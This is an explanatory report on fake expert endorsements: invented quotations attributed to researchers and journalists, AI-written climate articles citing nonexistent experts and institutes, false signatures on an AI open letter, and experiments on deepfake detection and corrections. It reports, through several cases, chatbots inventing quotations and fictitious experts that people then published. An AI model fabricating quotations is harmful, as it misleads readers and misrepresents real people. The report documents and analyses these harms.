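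Intention complicates the definition. The four co-authors may well believe what the paper says, and someone who sincerely uses AI to argue for a wrong conclusion is not deceiving anyone about that conclusion. They could fairly be accused, however, of misrepresenting how independent the AI was. The machine-written papers published under Spinellis's and Topol's names fit the definition better, because their makers plainly knew that the authorship was false. Using the term loosely could also make it easy to dismiss any unwelcome paper as fake without answering its arguments.

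The evidence for a flood is also thin. Acquier and Cossey, in an unreviewed discussion draft, build their case on a single article. The group that wrote that article has produced at least one more, but two papers are not a flood, and critics could have answered both in detail.

Acquier and Cossey expect academics to respond mainly by relying on journal rankings and on lists of predatory journals, which charge authors but do little real review. They find this understandable because scientists who argue with such papers spend time on them, risk intimidation and may make a settled question look open. But rankings and lists help only people who know about them, and a journalist or a member of parliament would be unlikely to consult one. *Science of Climate Change* was also not on the best-known list of predatory journals when Acquier and Cossey checked.

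### Four chatbots and an ocean-heat paper

In 2026, Cohler, Legates and both Soons published a paper on ocean heat in the same journal, joined by Kesten Green, a marketing scientist, and Ole Humlum, a retired geoscientist at the University of Oslo. It focuses on Argo, a fleet of nearly 4,000 robotic floats that measure the temperature and saltiness of the sea. Most of the heat that greenhouse gases trap ends up in the ocean, so these measurements are among the best evidence of warming. The paper argues that the floats are too few and the uncertainties too large to show that the ocean is warming.

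This time Grok appears in the acknowledgements instead of the author list. According to a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article republished by Mother Jones, the authors credit Grok, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT with substantial help in drafting, research, developing the concepts and summarising the literature, and with "critical independent 'peer review'". They say they left the chatbots off the author list only because many journals forbid listing them, which they describe as prejudice against AI.

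It is hard to tell from an acknowledgement how much of the paper the chatbots wrote, but the claim about peer review is easier to judge. A reviewer is independent if she had no part in the work and the authors did not choose her. The chatbots helped to draft the manuscript, and the authors chose them, prompted them and decided which of their criticisms to accept. Using a chatbot to look for mistakes is sensible, but it is closer to asking a colleague to proofread than to peer review.

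Henri Drake, who studies the Earth system at the University of California, Irvine, said that the paper "gets everything completely backwards", because Argo's designers chose the number of floats so they could measure ocean warming within the range of uncertainty they wanted. Kevin Trenberth, who contributed to three IPCC assessments, called it "absolute nonsense" and did not want to spend time on it. One of Cohler's posts about the paper had nearly half a million impressions.

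The most misleading endorsement in the ocean-heat paper did not require AI. A press release called the authors "leading scientists", and Cohler listed his affiliation as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT said that he had held a post there as a private music teacher from October 2025 to the beginning of February 2026, and that researchers should generally list MIT only on work they do as part of their role. The affiliation had some basis, but readers would naturally assume that an MIT scientist had studied the ocean.

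### An expert and an institute that did not exist

In early June 2025 MSN, Microsoft's news service, carried an article titled "Why Top Experts Are Rethinking Climate Alarmism" from Climate Cosmos, a website run by a German company. The article, credited to "Kathleen Westbrook M.Sc Climate Science", said the Global Climate Research Institute had found that 65% of climate professionals preferred practical, hopeful messages to frightening ones. DeSmog's *AI 'Slop' Websites Are Publishing Climate Science Denial* (2025) found that neither Westbrook nor the institute exists.

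The fabricated survey is cleverer than the fabricated name because it claims only that most specialists dislike alarming language, without denying climate change. Many readers would find that believable, and few would think to check it. The survey also supplies the agreement of other experts, which Goldman's novice looks for.

AI probably wrote the article, though DeSmog did not establish this. Another piece on the site, Climate Cosmos, opened with a chatbot's reply offering to help write the article and to search for the latest information first. That piece had no AI label, although the site's policy promised to disclose AI-generated content. Climate Cosmos published several stories a day with only a few contributors.

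The people behind the site may not have had a political aim. Philip Newell of Climate Action Against Disinformation, a coalition of campaign groups, thought it was mostly low-grade content made for clicks, not an organised campaign. The site also published articles in favour of climate action and a video on the ten snowiest cities in Hawaii. Its director, Matthias Binder, told DeSmog that the company had no interest in spreading misinformation, had taken the articles in question offline and was tightening its checks. MSN removed all of the company's content in July.

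Campaigners with a clear aim did use the site. The Heartland Institute, an American group that disputes mainstream climate science, cited its content, as did the blog Watts Up With That and a German climate-sceptic institute. CFACT, another such group, reprinted one of its articles. DeSmog does not say that any of them repeated the invented survey. Still, a careless fabrication could enter a political argument this way if each group relies on the one before it and nobody checks whether the institute behind the site has an address.

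### A misleading report that did not need AI

In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a report in which five longtime critics of mainstream climate science argued that greenhouse gases do less harm than most researchers believe. The government drew on the report in its effort to withdraw the legal finding that underlies US limits on those gases. Several scientists whose work was cited complained that the report misdescribed their findings.

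One was Zeke Hausfather, whose research had shown that past climate models predicted global warming well. He said the report's authors had ignored that finding and taken a single figure from the paper's supplementary material to cast doubt on models. Another was Ben Santer, who did early work identifying the human "fingerprint" in the pattern of warming. He said the report misrepresented his research on why the upper atmosphere cools while the lower atmosphere warms. Santer is a good authority on what his own papers say, though he is not a neutral observer of this government. In Carbon Brief's *Prof Ben Santer*, he accused it of "a systematic attempt to dismantle climate science".

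The dispute is partly about interpretation. Researchers may use someone else's data to support a conclusion that the original author rejects, and science would suffer if they couldn't. Such a citation becomes a false endorsement when it leads readers to think that the cited scientist agrees. The Energy Department's report could have avoided this with a sentence saying that Hausfather had drawn the opposite conclusion from his results.

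The papers by Hausfather and Santer are easy to find, unlike the nonexistent studies cited in the *Make America Healthy Again* report. They would have passed an automated reference check, and it took someone who knew the work to see the problem.

### Why there are so few fake videos of climate scientists

No well-documented campaign of deepfakes impersonating named climate scientists seems to have come to light, though the technology to make them exists. beSpacific's *Scientists are falling victim to deepfake AI video scams* describes a study in which researchers used only publicly available material to make test clips of the activist Greta Thunberg and of Richard Lindzen, a retired atmospheric physicist who doubts that climate change is a serious threat.

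Synthetic video does appear in the climate debate, but it usually shows something other than expert endorsement. In 2025 a fake clip of Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, misrepresented a policy on zero-emission cars. According to DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025), the original TikTok post was labeled as AI-generated. Before the UN climate summit in Belém, Brazil, that November, a video appeared to show the city under water. According to AFP's *AI-generated disinformation tactics spotted ahead of COP30* (2025), researchers at the Observatory for Information Integrity said that the reporter, the people and the flood were all invented. TikTok had left the video up after they flagged it.

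That video was one of more than 14,000 examples of disinformation about the summit that campaigners counted between July and September. The examples AFP described concerned the host city and whether it was fit to hold the event. *AI detection was built for faces. Climate deception targets environments*, a Tech Policy Press article, makes the same point in its title and warns that false images during a disaster can lead to deaths by confusing people about where the danger is.

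Money probably explains part of the difference. Fake doctors were mostly made to sell supplements or collect views, and a climate scientist has no obvious product to recommend. People faked physicists talking about 3I/ATLAS because millions were curious about aliens, but a lecture on ocean heat would earn little advertising revenue.

Someone who wants to change climate policy also has better options than faking a scientist's endorsement. A fake announcement by a prime minister is more alarming than a fake remark by a glaciologist, and the public would recognise few climate scientists. The famous ones tend to have such well-known views that a sudden reversal would look suspicious. Groups that reject mainstream climate science can turn to real people with credentials, such as Soon and Legates, who will willingly argue the groups' position and won't disavow it later.

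These explanations are guesses, and the lack of reports is only weak evidence that the videos do not exist. Fact-checkers find fakes mainly when the victims or their colleagues notice them, so a video of a little-known hydrologist in a language few fact-checkers speak might circulate for months unreported.

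## Which AI researchers and critics have been falsely quoted in debates about AI?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of LLMs, is the best-known AI specialist to be falsely quoted. Invented quotations have also been attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and Emily Bell, who directs the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. In most of these cases, someone used an AI tool to write about AI or its effects and did not check the quotations, as in the story about an AI agent that Ars Technica retracted. In the dispute over whether AI could cause a catastrophe, an open letter included false signatures.

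### Emily Bender and BlenderBot 3

On 21 February 2024 Biharprabha, a news website in the Indian city of Patna, published an article about Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. It quoted Emily Bender as saying that Meta "continues to struggle with addressing biases and misinformation within its AI models". Bender had no record of speaking to the site. According to The Quint's *AI Invents Quote From Real Person in Article by Bihar News Site*, the article contained two false quotations from her and called her a leading researcher in AI ethics, though she is a professor of linguistics.

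Bender occasionally searches news sites for her name because the many journalists she talks to do not always tell her when their articles come out. One search turned up the Biharprabha article, which had the byline "BP Staff" and no mention of AI. She emailed the editor, and the site's co-founder, Abhishek Bharadwaj, replied that they had prompted Google's Gemini to write a story about BlenderBot 3's "latest blunder". The site removed the quotation and added a retraction at the bottom.

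News stories about a company's blunder usually quote a critic, so a model writing such a story will probably include one too. Bender is a likely choice because the press often quotes her on LLMs. She pointed out on X that the people at Biharprabha probably did not know who she was.

In 2023, a website called Enlightened Mindset published an AI-generated article with an invented quotation from Reuben Binns, an Oxford researcher who works on machine learning and data protection. Binns predicted that within a few years this would be a common experience for anyone whose name is online.

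### Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*

In May 2026, Steven Rosenbaum, who runs the nonprofit Sustainable Media Center, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth. Reporters at The New York Times checked parts of it and found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations. Their article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, includes replies from four of the people quoted.

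The book credits Swisher with the line "The most sophisticated AI language model is like a mirror" and with further remarks about machines that reflect our morality. Swisher said she "never said that" and complained that ChatGPT made her sound as if she had "a stick up [her] butt".

It also attributes two quotations to Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, including "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth — they're how we construct truth". Barrett replied that neither quotation is in her book and that both are wrong.

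The words credited to Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, are genuine, but she said them in a 2023 radio interview, not in *Artificial Unintelligence*, the book Rosenbaum cites. Lee McIntyre, a philosopher at Boston University, wrote the first half of the quotation credited to him, about "a form of ideological supremacy", but did not recognise the second half, in which people use falsehood "not to misinform, but to displace truth as a societal value".

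Rosenbaum admitted on 18 May, a day after the reporters first contacted him, that the book had "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes". He said he had not meant to fabricate anything and had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, as the acknowledgements disclosed. He promised to correct future editions, which will not fix the copies people already own.

He also argued that the mistakes did not diminish the larger questions the book raises. He is right about the questions, but the quotations were part of the book's evidence about what experts think, and readers cannot tell which are genuine. *The Future of Truth* also had real endorsements, including a foreword by the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. Her name may have made the invented quotations look more reliable, although people who write forewords seldom check quotations.

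### Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter

Peter Vandermeersch edited two leading newspapers, *De Standaard* in Brussels and *NRC* in Amsterdam, before running the Irish business of the publisher Mediahuis. In October 2025 he began a newsletter about the future of journalism as a Mediahuis fellow. One of its themes was that journalists must verify what they publish.

In early March 2026, Dutch freelance journalist Menno van den Bos contacted the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) and the Tow Center about Vandermeersch's write-up of their project on journalism in 2050. The write-up quoted eight people, supposedly from the project, but van den Bos could not find the quotations there or anywhere else, according to Bell's *Did I Really Say That?* (CJR, 2026).

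*NRC*, Vandermeersch's old newspaper, then analyzed the whole newsletter. It found dozens of quotations, across 15 of the 53 posts, that did not appear in the articles and studies he cited. Seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had not made the statements, according to The Irish Times' *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media* (2026).

Bell was one of them. Vandermeersch had quoted her as saying that "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". When *NRC* asked whether she had said this, she answered, "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot."

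In *I am admitting my mistake* (2026), Vandermeersch explains that he summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Notebook tool and worked from the summaries. He says he "wrongly put words into people's mouths" when he should have presented them as paraphrases, and that some of the words reflected his own interpretation.

It is therefore unclear whether the tools invented whole quotations or Vandermeersch put quotation marks around their summaries. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) argues that the difference matters, because turning a summary into direct speech would be a further failure on his part. Bell rejects the idea that she was paraphrased, since she had said nothing of the kind. Both accounts could be partly right if a summary credited her with an invented idea and Vandermeersch added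 the quotation marks.

Vandermeersch also admitted that he had known for months that some of the quotations were false and had not corrected them. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Vandermeersch first learned of the problem in 2025, when false quotations came to light in two of his articles. The quotations began as accidents, but after that he knowingly left false statements in print under real people's names.

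Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch from the fellowship on 19 March 2026. The *Sunday Independent* and the *Belfast Telegraph* took down the posts they had reprinted. Before *NRC* published its story, Vandermeersch had not told the Irish editors, who had reported to him only months earlier.

The columnist Fintan O'Toole concluded in The Irish Times that the only responsible way for journalists to use AI is not to use it. The newspaper's other article called this unrealistic and probably undesirable. Mediahuis already required direct quotations to match the speaker's words. O'Toole could reply that Vandermeersch knew this rule as well as anyone in the business and still broke it. That is a good reason to have a second person check quotations, but not enough reason to ban AI tools.

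### The Grokipedia remarks of "Dr. Emily Bell"

Bell's name had been misused several months earlier. In October 2025 the Tow Center set up an LLM agent to sort through Google Alerts and report news stories that cited its research. Less than a week later Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an AI-generated rival to Wikipedia, and the agent began to report articles on unfamiliar websites that quoted "Dr. Emily Bell" about Grokipedia, though Bell has no doctorate. CJR's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025) describes what the centre found.

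The site Berawang News quoted the fictitious Dr Bell as saying that bringing AI into information sharing "could be transformative, but it also raises questions about accountability and ethics". Two other sites, Leravi and Indian Defense Review, also fabricated remarks by her about Grokipedia. The Berawang article carried the byline of John M. Anderson, supposedly a former Washington Post and Politico journalist. The real John Anderson, who did work for both, had nothing to do with the site.

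Biharprabha and Vandermeersch's publishers corrected the record, but CJR does not mention any correction by these sites. It doubts that the sites have many readers and worries more about what would happen if one such article went viral.

People outside the publications that printed these fabrications uncovered all of them. Bender searched for her own name, the Tow Center had an automated alert, and reporters checked the work of Rosenbaum and Vandermeersch. Journalists and media critics are unusually well placed to notice a misquotation and get it corrected, so the number of known cases in debates about AI may reflect who is checking more than where the problem is worst.

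### Did the false words change anyone's position?

Most of these quotations are bland statements that many people could have made, such as that AI might be transformative but raises questions about ethics. Even a bland quotation can misrepresent someone's views, however. The false quotation from Bell presents Grokipedia's success as an open question that depends on how Musk handles accountability, whereas her research centre calls Grokipedia a "misinformation-peddling version of Wikipedia". If Bell shares her colleagues' opinion, the quotation makes her look considerably more favourable to Grokipedia than she is.

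Bender was also falsely quoted. The invented quotation is critical of Meta, as she might well be, but saying that the company "continues to struggle" with misinformation implies that it is trying and may eventually succeed. Bender's objection is more basic, because she doubts that this kind of system can be a reliable source of information at all. She told The Quint that LLMs only pick likely next words, so when the result is true, "that is just by chance". She said that the quotation did not sound like her, though she could see why someone might think it did.

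The false quotations misrepresent Barrett's position the most. Saying that emotions "aren't just" reactions implies that they are at least partly reactions, which she denies. In the second quotation, young people integrate "emotional and social signals", but in her theory signals are not emotional or social until the brain gives them that meaning. The quotations sound right to an outsider because they mention constructing truth and making meaning, and construction is the idea she is best known for.

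By contrast, McIntyre said that the ideas in his quotations were "concordant with my work" and objected mainly to the phrase "societal value". The words attributed to Broussard were her own. Swisher denied saying the words attributed to her and otherwise objected mainly to their style.

These examples suggest that a model tends to give an expert the opinion that people in that field usually express. If so, invented quotations are most likely to misstate the positions of experts who disagree with their colleagues, and journalists often most want to quote those experts. For an expert who holds a common opinion, only the wording would be wrong. This is a guess from fewer than ten quotations, and testing it systematically would require comparing many invented quotations with what the same people have actually written.

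In September 2025 the site WebProNews falsely attributed a statement to Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. EFF said the statement was "not at all in line with EFF's stance". Another site, WinBuzzer, had published an invented quotation from her in a June story about a lawsuit over pirated books in Microsoft's AI training data, and then reused it in two later stories. WinBuzzer's editor blamed his AI tools and said that, for some reason, they kept making up quotations from EFF in particular. This is probably because EFF is well known.

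The known cases probably overstate how far false quotations differ from people's real views, because an expert is more likely to notice and complain about words she disagrees with. If the words are close to her real view, she may not be sure whether she said them. Bell spent time looking for an occasion when she might have discussed immersion, and McIntyre said only that, to his knowledge, he had never used the phrase.

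Four of the false quotations also share a structure in which the speaker denies one thing to assert another. The quotation attributed to Bell contrasts immersive technology with immersive understanding, the one attributed to Barrett contrasts reacting to truth with constructing it, and those attributed to Swisher and McIntyre contain similar contrasts. Chatbots use this device constantly, but people use it too, so it is a poor test of whether AI wrote something. One reader suspected that Vandermeersch had used AI to write his apology because it contained the sentence "That was not just careless—it was wrong".

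### The dispute over catastrophic risk

Some leading researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, believe that future AI systems could escape human control and perhaps wipe out humanity. Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun considers such fears far-fetched, and Bender and others think the fears distract people from the harm that AI already does.

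Since nobody can test the prediction directly, people who follow the dispute pay close attention to who is on each side. In October 2026 Hinton publicly answered Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had attacked his predictions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. A fake video of Hinton changing his mind would help his opponents.

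No well-documented deepfake of Hinton, Bengio, LeCun or another leading researcher seems to have played a part in this dispute. The known deepfakes of people in AI mostly show company executives, and their makers had other purposes. In October 2025, a deepfake of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang promoted a cryptocurrency scheme on YouTube while Huang was giving a speech. The fake stream drew up to 100,000 viewers, five times as many as the real event, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake of Nvidia CEO Used in Crypto Scam Livestream* (2025).

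The same month, KQED's *Deepfake Videos Just Got More Realistic…and More Dangerous* mentioned a popular fake clip, made with OpenAI's own video app, Sora, of the company's head, Sam Altman, shoplifting in a department store. The film-maker Adam Bhala Lough also made a deepfake of Altman for a documentary, using an actor in India, and has talked openly about it (Fortune, 2026).

As with climate scientists, the reasons are probably that the famous researchers have well-known views and that campaigners can find real supporters. Nolan (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* that an October 2025 letter against building "superintelligence", AI that would surpass all of humanity, was signed by people from AI science, politics and religion, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. Papers falsely credited to real people, such as the AI researcher Stuart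 Russell, advertised fake journals and took no side in the dispute.

### False signatures on the 2023 pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, the list of signatories already had Altman and Bill Gates near the top before publication. If Altman had signed, he would have been asking his own company to stop.

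The institute's Anthony Aguirre told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name reappeared after the letter came out, as did the rapper Ja Rule's. Vice reported that people had also signed as LeCun and as Chinese President Xi Jinping. The institute stopped displaying new names until it could check them.

The false signatures required only a website form, not AI, just as the joke names on the Oregon Petition had required only a reply card. Nobody seems to have established who submitted the false signatures. Xi's was surely a joke, since it misspelled the name of his country. LeCun's was more misleading because it was believable and put him on the side of the argument he opposed. He said on Twitter that he had not signed, and the institute removed his name.

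The false names mainly harmed the letter itself. Several people who work in AI told Gorrell that some of the signatures shocked them, and that they "didn't trust any of it" because the list was almost impossible to check. Yet many of the important signatures were genuine. A Reuters reporter confirmed that Elon Musk had signed, and Mila, the institute Yoshua Bengio founded, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. There is no evidence that an opponent of the letter added the false names to discredit it.

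The letter also cited research by people who disagreed with it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Bender, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors, describes the harm that LLMs can do. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that they responded on 31 March, objecting that the letter encouraged fear of imagined "digital minds" and neglected the damage AI was already doing. The citation was real, and the paper does warn about LLMs, but a reader could easily have assumed that Bender and her co-authors supported the letter.

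The Future of Life Institute now confirms each signatory's email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the names. It marks a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or the person has publicly declared support. The Leiden Declaration is a statement about AI and mathematics with 4,443 names, and its *Signatories* page shows whether each person signed with an ORCID or a verified email address. An email check proves only that someone controls the address, and an ORCID is hardly stronger proof. Direct contact is much better evidence, but contacting all of the roughly 134,000 people who have signed the institute's statement on superintelligence would be impractical.

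## Do people believe fabricated experts, and does exposing the fake undo the effect?

A view count measures how often a video was played, not how many viewers believed it. Measuring belief takes experiments, which researchers have used to test whether people can tell a fake from a real recording, whether the fake changes their minds, and whether a warning or correction undoes that change. These are separate questions because a viewer may recognise a fake and still think less of the person in it.

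### Can people recognise a fake?

Doss, Mondschein and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*, tested how well Americans recognise deepfakes about climate change. The speakers were the oceanographer Timothy Gallaudet and the young activist Greta Thunberg, who accept mainstream climate science, and the meteorologist Richard Lindzen and the young activist Naomi Seibt, who dispute it. Each fake showed the speaker arguing for the opposite of their real view. About 3,000 people each watched four clips of 10 to 15 seconds, one per speaker, without knowing how many were fake.

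Adults in a nationally representative sample identified 46% of the fakes. A group of 87 Carnegie Mellon University students, who probably knew more than most people about AI, identified 80%. Participants could also answer that they couldn't tell, so guessing would not give 50%.

Adults, teachers, school principals and middle school students were all worse at spotting fakes of the two scientists than at recognising real clips of them. The gap was widest among adults watching Lindzen, who were 39 percentage points less likely to be right about the fake than about the real clip. This may be because the fake Lindzen expressed the view most climate scientists hold, which would not seem odd to someone who had never heard of him. Adults who said they had considered the speaker's known views were about 38 points more likely to be right about a real clip and about 22 points more likely to be right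 about a fake, though the figure for fakes is statistically uncertain. If familiarity helps, most scientists are easy to impersonate, because few people know their views.

Doss and colleagues measured whether people could recognize the fakes, but not whether the fakes changed anyone's opinion about the climate. The fakes are also now several years old.

Newer deepfakes are harder to spot. For *DF26* (2026), researchers showed a new collection to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, who could watch each video up to ten times. The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two earlier collections. The researchers describe 52.6% as barely above chance, but the volunteers were not simply guessing. They called only 24% of the real videos fake, whereas someone guessing would call real and fake videos fake equally often. The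 general public might well do worse than these volunteers.

People may do even worse with still pictures. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) lists nine studies of realistic fake faces, and in several of them untrained people did about as well as guessing.

In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether the speaker in a video was the person named, and they were right about 73.3% of the fakes. That sample is too small for a precise estimate, but a larger experiment, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), found similar accuracy, with 72% for deepfakes and 79% for real videos. Its participants were equally confident about both, so they could not use their confidence to tell when a fake had fooled them.

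Cloned voices are also hard to detect. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 adults under 31 on both faces and voices. Participants did better than chance on each, but those who were good with faces were not reliably good with voices. Skill at spotting fake faces may therefore not help someone detect a cloned voice added to real footage.

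### Are listeners becoming too suspicious?

People can also mistake genuine recordings for fakes. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether voice clips were real, and compared the results with a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fake clips barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have become more suspicious of all recordings.

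Greater suspicion alone would have raised listeners' accuracy on the fakes, because they would have called more of them fake. That accuracy stayed level, so listeners must also have become worse at telling real recordings from fakes, presumably because the fakes improved. The fakes from commercial voice services, which anyone can buy, were the hardest to spot, at 61.3% accuracy. The players were volunteers, and at least some of the real recordings were new to the game, so part of the change may come from the clips.

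Training people to spot deepfakes has had mixed results. *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes* (Huang and Hu, 2025) found that practical tips improved detection. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not help them identify the fakes. Tips probably help as long as fakes contain visible mistakes, which developers keep removing.

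### Do fakes change what people believe?

In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) searched 2,004 papers for studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour, and found 22.

In May 2021, Lee and Hameleers ran the experiment closest to the fake doctors on TikTok (*Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions*, 2025). They divided 308 American Facebook users into three groups. One group watched a 38-second interview in which "Dr Sarah Jones", an invented doctor at the World Health Organization, said that drinking cold water after a meal causes cancer. The researchers made the video by putting a real doctor's face on a research assistant. A second group read a post that credited the same claim to Jones, and a control group saw a post about a meteor shower. Participants then rated three doubtful statements about cold drinks from 1 (completely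 disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

The average rating was 3.10 after the video, 2.63 after the written post and 2.41 in the control group. The video therefore had a small effect, and the average participant still disagreed with the statements. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that the difference between video and text is statistically significant only when the analysis adjusts for participants' existing false beliefs. The written post, which resembled an invented quotation, had no measurable effect relative to the control group, though groups of about 100 are too small to reveal a slight one.

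The video had more influence on people who said they were keen to reach accurate conclusions and check several sources. People who cared about cancer prevention were more willing than others to check the claim if they had read the post, but not if they had watched the video, perhaps because seeing a doctor on screen made checking feel unnecessary.

Lee and Hameleers did not compare Jones with an ordinary speaker, so they measured the effect of video, not expertise. Political experiments suggest that video has no consistent advantage. Barari, Lucas and Munger found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that deepfakes were about as credible as misinformation in text or audio. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), 443 people saw, heard or read about invented political scandals. Homemade deepfakes gave some viewers false memories and in some cases reduced their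 stated intention to vote for a politician by up to 20%, but plain text was often as effective.

The view count of the "thermometer leg" video and the comments under it don't show how many people trusted it or bought the probiotic. The people who bookmarked it presumably meant to come back to it, which is evidence of interest but not of belief.

### Does a warning or correction undo the effect?

A warning usually reduces a fake's influence without eliminating it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a video in which an invented local official, John Carter, seemed to admit on a hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. They also filmed a real version with an actor. In one experiment, 275 Americans rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). Some first saw a general warning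 that deepfakes exist, and others saw a specific warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake. A control group, for whom noise covered the incriminating words, rated his guilt −0.29 on average.

| Warning before the video | Average guilt rating, deepfake | Average guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect, measured from the control group's rating. Many people who accepted the warning still relied on the video. In an earlier experiment with 175 people, 52 of those who had seen the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. A third experiment, with an invented vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat, gave similar results.

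Since Carter does not exist, it is hard to say what participants should have answered. Some may have treated the confession as true within the story, as people do when a film character confesses. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out, although nothing in the participants' written explanations suggested it.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. In the video, an invented witness accused an invented politician of driving away from a car crash. Deepfake warnings again reduced belief in the accusation without removing it. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as Dr Anjali Patel, a respected local GP (family doctor), or as a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud. People who heard that she was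 a GP believed her more, and the warning had a larger effect on them. The warning and the fraud convictions together cut the video's effect by only about half.

Unsurprisingly, a respected doctor was more convincing than a convicted fraudster, but being a GP gave her no special knowledge of who was driving. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much a medical title adds to the credibility of a medical claim.

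Spearing and colleagues suggest that when a correction clears the only suspect in a crash, people fall back on the accusation because they have no other explanation. This explanation could matter more for science. A correction to a fake doctor's claim could avoid the problem by also giving the right answer. Someone who hears only that Jonathan Shaw never called metformin useless may still wonder whether it is, whereas someone who also hears what the trials found has an answer to replace the false claim. None of these experiments tested such a correction. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* similarly recommends checking separately whether the named expert made the claim and whether the claim is true.

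The harm to the person impersonated can be harder to repair. For *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Michael Hameleers and three colleagues showed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands either a real speech or a fake one. The American fake showed the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch fake showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

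Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that viewers found deepfake videos of politicians much less believable than real speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. People who initially supported the politicians changed their opinion most. A fact-check shown straight after the video made it even less believable but did not restore the politician's reputation. Viewers did not adopt the views they had heard, and most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

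These are group averages, so the few people who believed the video may account for some of the damage. But Clark and Lewandowsky also found an effect among people who said they knew the video was fake, so believers are unlikely to account for all of it.

The Debrief describes an experiment with over 400 people, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, in which labelling science posts as AI-generated made false ones more credible and accurate ones less so. The label indicates only how a post was produced, and readers may draw the wrong conclusion from it about whether the post is true.

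A full explanation may work better than a label. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* reports a follow-up study of 300 people who were told what had been fake, and it found no lasting measurable change in their beliefs or memories. But a researcher explained the deception to those participants, and someone scrolling through TikTok doesn't get that explanation.

### From politicians to scientists

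Only one of these experiments used real scientists as speakers, and it did not measure persuasion.

| Experiment | Who appeared in the fake | Subject | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doss and colleagues | Two real scientists and two real activists | Climate change | Recognition |
| Lee and Hameleers | An invented doctor | Cancer | Belief |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | An invented official and an invented influencer | Bribery, eating meat | Belief after a warning |
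| Spearing and colleagues | An invented witness, in one version a GP | A car crash | Belief after a warning |
| Hameleers and colleagues, in Petrova | Two real politicians | Extremism | Reputation, with and without a fact-check |

The results for politicians probably understate how persuasive a fake scientist can be. Viewers already had firm opinions of Pelosi and could see that the speech was out of character. Few viewers know a diabetes specialist's views on metformin or can judge the claim themselves, so they have fewer grounds for doubting the video. The fakes of Pelosi and Buma were also deliberately extreme, whereas a forger who wants to sell a supplement will usually choose a plausible claim.

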